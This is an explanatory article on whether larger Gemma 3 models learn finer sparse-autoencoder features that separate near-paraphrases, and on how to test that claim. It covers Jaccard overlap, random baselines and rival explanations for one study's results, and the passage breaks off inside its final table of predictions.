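# Do larger language models learn finer-grained features that separate near-paraphrases, and how could the claim be tested?

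## How a model's features are found and compared

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. All its intermediate results are long lists of numbers. Nobody designed these lists, and a person can learn almost nothing by looking at one. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, try to break the lists into parts that correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. They call these properties features.

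In five models of Google's Gemma 3 family, two wordings of the same sentence tended to share fewer features the larger the model was. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) suggests that larger models may have finer features, which could explain this result. Whether that explanation is right depends a good deal on how researchers find features and on what it means for two sentences to share one.

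### Activation vectors and directions

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (62 in the largest Gemma 3 model). Each layer adds to every vector, using information from earlier tokens and further computation on the vector itself. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. Information flows only forwards along the text, so only the final token's vector can depend on the whole sentence. Karne therefore uses that vector to represent the sentence at each layer studied.

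The usual hypothesis is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation vector $x$ as a sum of feature directions $w_i$, each multiplied by the strength $f_i$ with which its feature is present:

$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

An absent feature has strength zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from vectors for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty.

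A feature is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third but warned against settling on a definition too early. Researchers therefore have no agreed way yet to count the features in a given model.

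A network can store more features than its vector has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so the directions of these features can't all be perpendicular to one another. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

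Superposition works as long as few features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three feature directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, measuring the vector along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If all three features are present with equal strength, the directions cancel, and the vector is the same as if no feature were present. A space of many dimensions can represent far more features than it has dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. However, a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

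### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy network the researcher can look up the feature directions. In a real model nobody knows them, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for estimating them. It is a separate and much simpler network that learns, from billions of activation vectors, to rebuild each one from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

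$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a list $z$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each of $M$ learned directions (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its number in $z$, then adds the results and a constant offset to give the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) adopted this term to distinguish the learned directions from the model's own features, which latents may or may not match. Many papers, including Karne's, use "feature" for both, so the "features" in the measurement above are, strictly speaking, latents.

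Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the nonzero entries of $z$, the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that, with a dictionary of fixed size, fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction.

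The function $\sigma$ determines which latents are active. An older choice, the ReLU, sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest, including many small positive values on tokens where the feature is absent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced it with the JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent, learned in training. It keeps values above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets all others to zero. They dropped the penalty term because TopK already fixes the number of active latents.

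The choice of activation rule can affect the comparison of two sentences. Under JumpReLU, a latent can be just above its threshold for one wording and just below it for the other, so a tiny change in the activation vector looks like the loss of a whole latent. Under TopK, only the $k$ largest latents are active, so whether a latent is active depends on the values of the others. Suppose $k$ is 10 and a rewording lifts some latent from eleventh place to ninth. The latent that was tenth becomes inactive even though its own value has not changed.

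An SAE's dictionary width is its number of latents, $M$, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Under JumpReLU, the number active varies from token to token. Whoever trains the SAE chooses both the width and a target for L0. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for the Gemma 3 models with widths from about 16,000 to a million and L0 targets between 10 and 150. They trained with a penalty that grows with the squared distance between L0 and its target, which keeps L0 close to the target.

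An SAE's width doesn't measure how many features the model contains. The first Gemma Scope release had more than 30 million latents in total, but Lieberum and colleagues note that many of them probably overlap. Some latents also never become active. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% were dead when they took no countermeasures, and 7% were dead in their largest dictionary when they did. Accurate reconstruction doesn't make width a reliable count either. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE of unlimited width could give every possible vector its own latent and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, yet reveal no structure.

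### Counting what two sentences share

An SAE reduces a sentence, at one layer, to a set of active latents. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, a follow-up to the Gemma 3 study, counts a latent as active when its value is above zero, which under JumpReLU means that it has cleared its threshold. The measure of agreement between two such sets $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard overlap, the number of latents in both divided by the number in either:

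$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the first sentence activates latents 1 to 10 and the second activates latents 5 to 14. They share six latents (5 to 10) and activate fourteen in total, so their Jaccard similarity is $J = 6/14 \approx 0.43$. Each sentence shares 60% of its latents with the other, but $J$ is lower because its denominator includes the four unmatched latents from each sentence.

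The conversion is simple when the sets have equal size. If each has $n$ latents and $c$ of them are common to both, the union has $2n - c$, so $J = c/(2n - c)$. Write $s = c/n$ for the shared fraction. Then $J = s/(2 - s)$, and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

With $J = 6/14$ this gives 0.6, as it should. The relation is nonlinear, so the same change in Jaccard overlap corresponds to different numbers of latents at different points on the scale. For two sets of ten latents, going from ten in common to nine lowers $J$ from 1 to 0.82, while going from two to one lowers it only from 0.11 to 0.05.

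$J$ is also below 1 whenever the two sets differ in size, even if one contains the other. If one sentence activates ten latents and the other activates the same ten plus ten more, $J$ is 0.5. When the sizes differ, the formula for $s$ gives the number of shared latents divided by the average size of the two sets. $J$ doesn't weight latents by activation strength, so a barely active latent counts as much as the strongest one.

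An overlap also has to be compared with the random baseline, which is the overlap between unrelated sentences, measured in the same way. In Karne's follow-up study, which used dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Gemma-3-27B, this baseline was far above chance. Two sets of fifteen latents drawn at random from a dictionary of that size would share about a hundredth of a latent on average, but an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one had a mean overlap of 0.13, compared with 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian rendering of its paraphrase. As shared fractions, those are very roughly 23% and 56%. Some latents evidently respond to things that most sentences have in common (for example, every vector here comes from the end of a sentence), and a comparison between models has to allow for them.

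### What counts as a paraphrase

In everyday usage, paraphrases are different wordings with the same meaning. Strictly, each sentence should follow from the other, but few pairs meet that standard. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, report that linguists mostly accept approximate equivalence, and they cite one, Clark, who held that any two forms in a language differ in meaning. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, define paraphrases as conveying the same or "almost" the same information. The pairs below, adapted from these two works, range from identical in meaning to subtly different.

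| One wording | The other wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge. | The new bridge was constructed by Wonderworks Ltd. | The emphasis; the facts are the same |
| Their buses seat 40 students each. | Their buses cram in 40 students each. | The speaker's attitude to the same facts |
| Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge. | Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge. | Possibly a fact: the bridge may be unfinished |

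*Near-paraphrases* are two sentences that say almost the same thing in different words and may differ slightly in meaning, emphasis or register.

Pairs like the one in the top row are scarce in ordinary collections. Bhagat and Hovy labelled the changes in sixty sentence pairs from two corpora. Switches between active and passive, which they count among the changes that best preserve meaning, made up 1% of the changes in each corpus, while synonym substitution made up 37% in one and 19% in the other. *Paraphrase Types for Generation and Detection* (Wahle, Gipp and Ruas, 2023) lists 161 active-passive changes and 6,366 changes to the wording itself in a corpus with finer annotation. Synonyms tend to introduce small differences of meaning. Bhagat and Hovy's list of synonym substitutions includes "slim" and "skinny", which most people would not consider equally complimentary.

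Experiments on language models have the same problem. For the Gemma 3 study, Karne defined a paraphrase as a semantically equivalent rephrasing "with different lexical choices", so a change of words is part of the definition. For the follow-up, Karne had native speakers check every pair, and 96% of the English pairs passed without correction. This is good evidence against outright errors. But the validators only gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the meaning was preserved, and they could answer yes for anything from a change of voice to a rewording such as "cram in".

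### Three meanings of "finer-grained"

The claim that larger models have finer-grained features can mean three things, each of which can be true without the others: a larger model has more features, it has narrower features, or the dictionary used to examine it has more latents.

A model might gain thousands of features for chess openings and Welsh place names and still represent "seat" and "cram in" exactly as a smaller model does, so having more features doesn't necessarily make it better at separating near-paraphrases. Features also differ in granularity, meaning how small a set of inputs they respond to. A feature for vehicles that hold a number of people is broad. One for vehicles that hold too many is narrower, and would be present for one bus sentence and absent for the other. Karne's suggestion concerns narrow features, those that "distinguish subtle differences between paraphrases".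 In an SAE, such a feature should appear as a separating latent, one that is active on one paraphrase but not the other. A separating latent doesn't always indicate a narrow feature, though, because one also appears when a latent's value falls below its threshold on one of the paraphrases.

Researchers choose the number of latents in a dictionary, so it is not a property of the model. If one dictionary with 16,000 latents and another with a million are trained on the same layer of the same model, the wider one will tend to have more specific latents, an effect known as feature splitting. Comparing models through dictionaries of equal width, as Karne did with 65,536 latents for each of the five, removes the most obvious form of this problem but may leave another. Gao and colleagues found, in a series of models built like GPT-4, that with the number of active latents held fixed, a larger model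 needs a wider dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error. If the Gemma 3 family behaves the same way, a dictionary of 65,536 latents represents the 27-billion-parameter model less completely than the 270-million-parameter one.

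## What was measured in five Gemma 3 models

Karne designed the March study to answer a different question, whether an SAE's latents respond to what a sentence means or to how it is written. Serbian suits this question because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple conversion changes a sentence's script without changing its words. Karne added paraphrases to see whether changing the script alters the set of active latents more or less than changing the words. The decline in paraphrase overlap with model size came from that comparison.

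### The sentences and the dictionaries

Karne used 30 triplets of English sentences of 7 to 13 words, each made up of an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate produced Serbian versions in Cyrillic, and a letter-by-letter conversion produced the Latin ones. The English, Cyrillic and Latin versions came to 270 texts. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, reviewed the translations. Karne also checked the sentences with LaBSE, a separate model that assigns similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The Cyrillic and Latin versions of a sentence had similarities above 0.95, paraphrases scored high but varied more, and unrelated sentences scored low.

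The five Gemma 3 models have 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. For each text, Karne passed the last token's activation vector through a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with 65,536 latents and a "medium" L0. McDougall and colleagues use "medium" for L0 targets between 30 and 60, and recommend it for most tasks, with either 65,536 or about 260,000 latents.

They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents at only four layers of each model, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. These are layers 5, 9, 12 and 15 in the smallest model and layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the largest. Karne's figures are averages over three or four layers per model. They compare the models at similar relative depths but don't show how early and late layers differ.

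A latent counted as active if its value exceeded 0.1. This seemingly arbitrary cut-off probably had no effect. In the follow-up study, Karne found that the active latents in a middle layer of the 27B model had learned thresholds between 201 and 5,198, so a latent there is either zero or far above 0.1.

### How the overlaps change with model size

The table gives the mean Jaccard overlap between each original sentence and its paraphrase, and between each original and an unrelated sentence (the random baseline).

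| Pair | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, paraphrase | 0.629 | 0.546 | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.477 |
| English, unrelated | 0.351 | 0.251 | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.193 |
| Serbian Latin, paraphrase | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.496 |
| Serbian Latin, unrelated | 0.493 | 0.341 | 0.262 | 0.235 | 0.210 |
| Serbian Cyrillic, paraphrase | 0.634 | 0.537 | 0.520 | 0.516 | 0.510 |
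| Serbian Cyrillic, unrelated | 0.469 | 0.365 | 0.267 | 0.242 | 0.218 |

English paraphrases had an overlap of 0.629 in the smallest model and 0.477 in the largest. Karne tentatively attributes this decline to features that "distinguish subtle differences between paraphrases", but does not test this explanation.

The decline in overlap is uneven. More than half of it (0.083 out of 0.152) occurs between 270M and 1B, and most of it (0.131) has occurred by 4B. The overlap then rises slightly at 12B before falling again. The case for finer features in larger models therefore depends heavily on the two smallest models, which probably understand the sentences least well.

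Overlap between unrelated English sentences, the baseline, falls by 0.158, almost the same as the 0.152 decline for paraphrases. In Serbian, the baseline falls much further than the paraphrase overlap, by 0.283 against 0.099 in Latin script and by 0.251 against 0.124 in Cyrillic. Finer features could lower both overlaps, since two unrelated sentences may share a broad feature, such as being about travel, but not a narrow one. Anything else that makes sentences in general less alike at their last token would also lower both. The decline in paraphrase overlap therefore can't be evidence about paraphrases in particular until the baseline is taken into account.

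### Three corrections for the baseline

There are at least three reasonable ways to correct the paraphrase overlap $P$ for the random baseline $R$, and they give three different answers for English.

| | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, $P - R$ | 0.278 | 0.295 | 0.277 | 0.292 | 0.284 |
| English, $P / R$ | 1.79 | 2.18 | 2.25 | 2.32 | 2.47 |
| English, $(P-R)/(1-R)$ | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
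| Serbian Latin, $(P-R)/(1-R)$ | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Serbian Cyrillic, $(P-R)/(1-R)$ | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The difference $P - R$, which measures how much more alike paraphrases are than unrelated sentences, stays near 0.28 in all five models, regardless of their size.

The ratio $P/R$ rises from 1.79 to 2.47, so paraphrases stand out more clearly from unrelated sentences in larger models. Part of this rise is arithmetic, because $P$ can't exceed 1 and the ratio therefore can't exceed $1/R$, which is 2.8 in the smallest model and 5.2 in the largest.

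The same ceiling limits the difference, $P-R$, to at most $1-R$. This maximum rises from 0.65 to 0.81, so a constant difference of 0.28 is a smaller fraction of it in the larger model. That fraction is the normalised overlap, $(P-R)/(1-R)$, which is 0 when paraphrases are no more alike than unrelated sentences and 1 when they activate identical sets. For English it falls from 0.43 to 0.35. The measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement between two raters beyond chance.

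One of the three corrections, arguably the most sensible, leaves a decline that Karne's hypothesis could explain. With the same correction, however, the normalised overlap in Serbian rises from 0.20 to 0.36 in Latin script and from 0.31 to 0.37 in Cyrillic. Larger models might still have finer features in Serbian, with their greater knowledge of the language outweighing the effect on overlap. But from 4B upwards, all nine values lie between 0.35 and 0.38, and none of the three rows has a clear trend. If larger models keep gaining features that separate paraphrases, this measure doesn't detect the gain over a nearly sevenfold increase in size.

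### The same numbers as counts of latents

If every sentence activates exactly 50 latents, two sentences with overlap $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their 50 latents. English paraphrases then share about 39 latents in the 270M model and 32 in the 27B model, while unrelated sentences share about 26 and 16. If the latents that a sentence shares with an unrelated one are general, and its paraphrase activates them too, the 50 latents divide as follows.

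| Of 50 latents active on an English sentence | 270M | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| General: shared even with an unrelated sentence | 26 | 16 |
| Shared with the paraphrase only | 13 | 16 |
| Shared with neither | 11 | 18 |

These counts are approximate. L0 is an average over all tokens, and the last token of a sentence may activate more latents than most. In the follow-up study, Karne used dictionaries with an L0 between 10 and 20. In the only layer for which the paper gives a count, an average of 22.4 latents were active at the last token. The conversion also assumes that the two sentences activate the same number of latents, and converting an average overlap isn't quite the same as averaging the converted overlaps.

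With those reservations, the counts are more informative than the overlaps. The larger model has about ten fewer general latents per sentence. In their place, it has three or four more latents that the paraphrase shares and six or seven more that it doesn't. Karne's finer features would have to be among the 18 separating latents in the bottom row, but some of the increase from 11 to 18 may come from latents that narrowly miss a threshold.

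With the general latents left out, the fraction shared with the paraphrase falls from about 53% to 48%. This is the same correction as in the normalised overlap, applied to shared fractions instead of Jaccard overlaps, and it doesn't depend on the assumed total of 50. The relative decline is about 9%, compared with 18% for the normalised overlap, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the scale.

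### One sentence in two scripts

Changing the script of a Serbian text alters the tokens but not the words or the meaning, and the overlap between the latents active in the two scripts rises with model size. The overlap should fall if latents simply became less stable as models grow, so that any change to a sentence, however trivial, switched many of them on or off. The Serbian result is therefore evidence against general instability as an alternative to finer features.

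| Pair | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.501 | 0.537 | 0.571 | 0.624 | 0.649 |
| Original in Latin, paraphrase in Cyrillic | 0.495 | 0.468 | 0.457 | 0.480 | 0.470 |
| Original in Latin, unrelated sentence in Cyrillic | 0.421 | 0.324 | 0.253 | 0.233 | 0.211 |

The baseline halves over the same range, so the normalised overlap rises even more steeply, from 0.14 to 0.56. Larger models evidently can keep many of the same latents active through a complete change of spelling. Karne concludes that changing the script disturbs the latents less than paraphrasing does. This is true on average across the five models, but in the 270M model changing the script disturbs them more (0.501, against 0.595 and 0.634 for paraphrases), and in the 1B model the two are about equal.

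The middle row of the table shows that when the paraphrase is in the other script, its overlap with the original falls by only 0.025 between the smallest and the largest model. When both are in Latin script, it falls by 0.099, so the decline is about three quarters smaller when the sentences don't share an alphabet. The smallest model seems to have many latents that respond to Serbian in Latin letters as such, which raises the overlap of any two sentences written that way, and the largest model has fewer. Losing such latents would lower the paraphrase overlap even if no feature became finer. English has only one script, so the same comparison isn't possible there, but English sentences may well share similar surface latents.

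An important weakness of the control is that small models may know little Serbian. In the 270M model, two unrelated sentences in Latin script have an overlap of 0.493, almost the same as one sentence in two scripts (0.501). A model that can barely tell Serbian sentences apart has little meaning to carry over from one script to the other. Some of the rise must then come from models learning Serbian, which could hide a moderate loss of stability. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues also found that the units associated with a particular language in a model depend strongly on the script, so the high overlap in the 27B model may not extend to other languages.

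The follow-up study offers direct evidence that the 1B model represents Serbian much less well than the 12B and 27B models do. Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian translation of its paraphrase, and whose automatically generated labels described a topic or meaning. The miss rate is how often these latents were inactive on another version of the same sentence. At the deepest of the four layers studied, the miss rate for Serbian was 54% in the 1B model, 33% in the 12B model and about 26% in the 27B model.

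The same data can be used to check stability in English, where the models' ignorance of the language is less of a problem. Averaged over the four layers, the selected latents missed the English paraphrase 9% of the time at 1B, 11% at 12B and 10% at 27B. They are about as stable in the larger models as in the smallest, which supports the conclusion from the two scripts. But the latents were selected for being active on a Russian paraphrase, which favours stable latents and excludes most of those that respond to a particular English wording. The follow-up also left out the 270M model, where the paraphrase overlap was highest.

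### What the last token contains

If a sentence ends with a full stop, its last token is normally the full stop. The sentences Karne prints in the follow-up paper are ordinary news, travel and educational prose, and nearly all end with one. The March study also took the last token, so wherever its sentences have final punctuation, it compares two punctuation marks. Karne writes that the Latin and Cyrillic versions share no tokens at all, but a shared full stop would be an exception, and the remark may refer only to the words.

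This could explain why the random baseline is so far above chance. Latents active on nearly every token can't account for it, because McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty against frequent latents and report that it can eliminate all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Latents for the end of a sentence are rare enough to survive the penalty and would still be active on every text in the study. Such latents exist in other dictionaries. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists at least eight with labels such as "sentence-ending full stops".

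A more serious worry is that a full stop might contain little information about the sentence before it. Earlier evidence is mixed. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) removed punctuation and common function words from texts, tested models on the result, and concluded that models often store context in such tokens. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) used interchange interventions, which replace the vector at one token with the vector from a different text and check whether the output changes to match. Full stops mattered in the early layers of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, but replacing the vector at the first sentence's full stop had a negligible effect in Gemma.

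However, that experiment tests whether a model later uses the information stored at the full stop, while Karne's measurement only requires the information to be there. The gap of about 0.28 between paraphrases and unrelated sentences in every model is good evidence that it is. The follow-up study also compared the last token with an average over all tokens, and only the last token cleanly separated related sentences from the baselines.

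The amount of a sentence's content stored at the final full stop may still vary with model size. If a larger model stores more there, fewer of the 50 or so active latents will be general ones for sentence endings and more will depend on the particular sentence. Both overlaps would then fall, even if no feature became narrower. Measuring at the last content word as well as at the full stop would help to distinguish this effect from narrower features.

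### Sample size and settings

The March study reports averages without confidence intervals, so readers have to guess how much of the pattern is noise. Suppose the overlap has a standard deviation of 0.12 across sentence pairs, a figure the study doesn't report. The standard error is then about 0.02 for the mean of 30 pairs and about 0.03 for the difference between two models, or less if the same pairs tend to score high in both. The English decline of 0.152 is about five times that and almost certainly real. The decline of 0.021 from 4B to 27B could easily be chance. The study also used the same 30 triplets for all five models, so any quirk in the paraphrasing affects every column of the table.

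Another problem with the Serbian results is that no Serbian speaker checked the Google Translate output used in the March study. For the follow-up, Karne had native speakers review Serbian paraphrases translated by Claude Opus 4.6. They accepted 71% unchanged, compared with 96% in English, and most of the corrections concerned meaning. Google Translate may have made errors more or less often than Claude, but some of the Serbian "paraphrases" in the March study probably weren't paraphrases.

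Karne also used a single SAE setting in March, and the overlaps are sensitive to the setup. In the follow-up, English paraphrases had a mean overlap of 0.63 in the 27B model, compared with 0.477 in March. That gap is as large as the whole decline from 270M to 27B. The follow-up differed from the March study in that its dictionaries had 16,384 latents and a lower L0, its sentences were about twice as long, and its paraphrasing instructions required names, numbers and technical terms to stay the same. When Karne switched to a dictionary of about 262,000 latents on the same model, the overlaps all fell, so dictionary width alone accounts for some of the gap.

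The follow-up partly replicates the March study across sizes, covering the 1B, 12B and 27B models with 300 sentences. Karne reports nearly identical random baselines for the three models. These baselines compare sentences across languages or scripts, so they don't contradict the falling English baseline in the March study. There, the overlap between Serbian sentences and unrelated English ones also changed little over this range, from about 0.20 to 0.16. The follow-up has no baseline for two unrelated English sentences, so this baseline, which matters most for the finer-features hypothesis, has been measured across model sizes only once.

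All five dictionaries had the same number of latents in March, so simple feature splitting can't explain the decline. But if the dictionary for the 27B model is less complete, the features it misses may include the fine distinctions Karne has in mind.

The March study did not test whether removing the separating latents during a run (ablation) changes the model's output, so some of them may not affect how the model continues either sentence.

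## The rival explanations and what each predicts

If every sentence activates 50 latents, two English paraphrases share about seven fewer latents in the largest Gemma 3 model than in the smallest. At least six mechanisms could produce this decline. Four are changes in the model, and two are effects of the measurement.

### Changes in the model

According to the *finer meaning* explanation, larger models have narrower features for sentence meaning, such as an overcrowding feature that is present for "Their buses cram in 40 students each" but not for "Their buses seat 40 students each".

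*Finer wording* works the same way, except that the narrower features concern vocabulary, register or syntax. SAEs do find latents of this kind. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) lists one that was active on 60% of English slang examples and 8% of literal ones. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), a classifier given a subset of latents identified parts of speech about as well as one given the whole activation vector, with roughly an eighth as many inputs. Neither result shows that larger models have more such features.

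Under *degraded understanding*, a larger model is worse at representing what two wordings have in common. Its feature for an enlarged heart might respond to "cardiomegaly" but not "big heart", while the smaller model's feature responds to both. Karne rejects this explanation, and it is the least plausible of the six, since larger models usually do better on language tasks. But the overlap alone can't exclude it, because a feature that wrongly misses one wording produces a separating latent, just as a narrow feature does.

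*Fewer common latents* would lower the overlap even if models treated paraphrases exactly as before. Let $g$ be the fraction of a sentence's latents that it shares even with an unrelated sentence, and let $q$ be the fraction of the remaining latents that it shares with its paraphrase. The total fraction shared with the paraphrase is then

$$s = g + (1 - g)\,q$$

If $g$ falls and $q$ stays the same, $s$ falls. In Karne's English data, $g$ falls from about 0.52 in the smallest model to 0.32 in the largest, and $q$ is about 0.53 in the smallest. Keeping $q$ at 0.53 gives $s \approx 0.68$ for the largest model, or a Jaccard overlap of 0.51. The measured value is 0.477, so the loss of common latents could account for about three quarters of the decline. The calculation doesn't show why $g$ fell, and finer features are one possible reason.

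### Effects of the measurement

An *SAE effect* would lower the overlap even though the model's own features stayed equally broad. McDougall and colleagues used the same widths and L0 targets for all five models, but those settings may suit some model sizes better than others.

The fixed dictionary width is the obvious rival explanation, but it may well be hiding finer features in the 27B model instead of creating the appearance of them. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need wider dictionaries, so the fixed width may be too narrow for the 27B model. In Karne's follow-up, a wider dictionary on the same model lowered the overlaps, so one that is too narrow should, if anything, raise them.

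Instability is a better candidate. A latent is unstable if it turns off when the activation vector has barely changed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a latent active on one text stayed active on a paraphrase, using TopK SAEs on GPT-2. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest latents active. For rare latents, the rate fell from 65% to 50% as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, while a fourfold increase in width hardly changed it.

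The Gemma dictionaries use JumpReLU, so their latents don't compete in this way, but a latent can still fall below its threshold. In one middle layer of the 27B model, Karne found that 11.6% of active latents were within 10% of their thresholds. The same share of 50 latents would be about six, close to the seven that need explaining. Instability can explain the decline only if smaller models have fewer latents near their thresholds, and Karne reports this figure only for the 27B model.

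Changes in SAE training can also make latents finer. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a latent that covered two senses of "too", as in "it was too hot" and "me too". An SAE trained with an added penalty on decomposable latents had a separate latent for each sense. Finding finer latents therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned finer features.

The last explanation, *position and sample*, is that the decline arises because Karne measured only a few layers, the final token and 30 sentence triplets. The choice of layers is probably the least serious of these, since in the follow-up the overlap between English paraphrases stayed roughly flat from the early layers to the late ones in all three models tested. The final token is a bigger concern than the small sample, because a full stop may hold more information about its sentence in a larger model.

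### Finer meaning and finer wording

Karne's description of the proposed features fits finer distinctions in meaning and finer distinctions in wording equally well. In the same paper, Karne suggests that larger models become "more sensitive to exact word choices", which is a matter of wording. Karne uses this to explain why the overlap between a Serbian sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other hardly changes with model size. Larger models may be better at recognising the same content across scripts, but their greater sensitivity to wording may cancel the gain.

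The two explanations are easy to confuse because a new word usually changes the meaning slightly. A latent that is active on "cram in" but not on "seat" might be responding to the overcrowding, the informal tone or the verb itself. Other sentences can help to distinguish these. A latent for overcrowding should also be active on "Their buses hold far too many students", which doesn't contain the verb, and inactive on "She crammed for the exam". A latent for the verb should do the opposite.

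No sharp line separates meaning from wording, but *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used a workable test for questions about chest X-rays. It kept a rewording only if a language model judged that the rewording and the original would have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible X-ray. For ordinary sentences, this test would count too little as meaning. "Seat" and "cram in" can describe the same bus with the same number of students, but "cram in" also shows what the speaker thinks of the arrangement. It seems better to count that attitude as meaning, and to count a difference as one of wording only if both sentences give a reader the same information.

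Sadanandan and Behzadan also found a latent that shows why the distinction matters. It responds to formal phrasing and belongs to an SAE for MedGemma 4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. Its value was 312 on "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 on "Big heart?". Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the difference, because of two questions that both contained the word "evidence", the more formal one gave 342 and the other gave 68.

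They then took 158 cases in which a rewording had reversed the model's answer, and removed this latent's change from the activation vector of the reworded question. This undid an average of 45% of the shift in the model's preference between yes and no, and restored the original answer in 23 cases. The latent separates paraphrases very well, but it makes the model's medical answers inconsistent. A larger model with more latents like this one would have a lower paraphrase overlap without understanding meaning any better. Of the six explanations, only finer meaning implies that the larger model understands meaning better.

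Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They start from a sentence such as "What is the official language of France?" and record how its activation vector changes under two kinds of edit. Some edits only reword the question, while others change its meaning, for instance by asking about the currency. For each kind, they average the products $\Delta z\,\Delta z^{\top}$ of the changes $\Delta z$ to give a matrix, $S_{\text{same}}$ for rewordings and $S_{\text{changed}}$ for changes of meaning. They then look for directions $v$ with a high ratio

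$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^{\top} S_{\text{changed}}\, v}{v^{\top} S_{\text{same}}\, v}$$

The numerator is the average squared movement along $v$ when the meaning changes, and the denominator is the same quantity for rewordings. The higher the ratio, the more the direction tracks meaning rather than wording. If the finer-meaning explanation is right, larger models should gain directions with high ratios for *small* changes of meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues did not test this. Their changes of meaning are much larger than the difference between "seat" and "cram in", and their nine models come from nine different families.

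### Why the decline favours none of them

A decline in overlap is evidence for one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. All six explanations can produce a decline, and none is precise enough to predict its size, so the decline barely changes their relative plausibility.

Several of these explanations can also be true together, and some would cause others. L0 is roughly fixed, so if a larger model has more features of wording, their latents will tend to displace others from the active set, possibly including some that both paraphrases shared. The model's understanding would then look degraded in the SAE even though the model still represented the shared meaning well. McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs with a penalty on frequent latents. Similarly, if that penalty removed more of these latents from the larger models' dictionaries, their loss would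 itself be an SAE effect.

More than one mechanism seems necessary to explain Karne's results. Losing common latents should lower every overlap, but the overlap between the same Serbian sentence written in two scripts rises with model size. Another mechanism must be raising it, most likely the larger models' better knowledge of Serbian.

### The predictions

The table shows what each explanation, acting alone, predicts as models get larger. The third column of predictions compares small changes in meaning with paraphrases that keep just as many of the original words.

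| Explanation | Random baseline | One sentence in two scripts | Small changes of meaning, at matched word overlap | Ablating separating latents | Dictionary width and L0 | Accuracy at judging paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finer meaning | Steady or falls | Steady | Separated more and more clearly than paraphrases | Alters outputs that depend on the difference in meaning | Decline at most settings, perhaps steeper in wide dictionaries | Rises |
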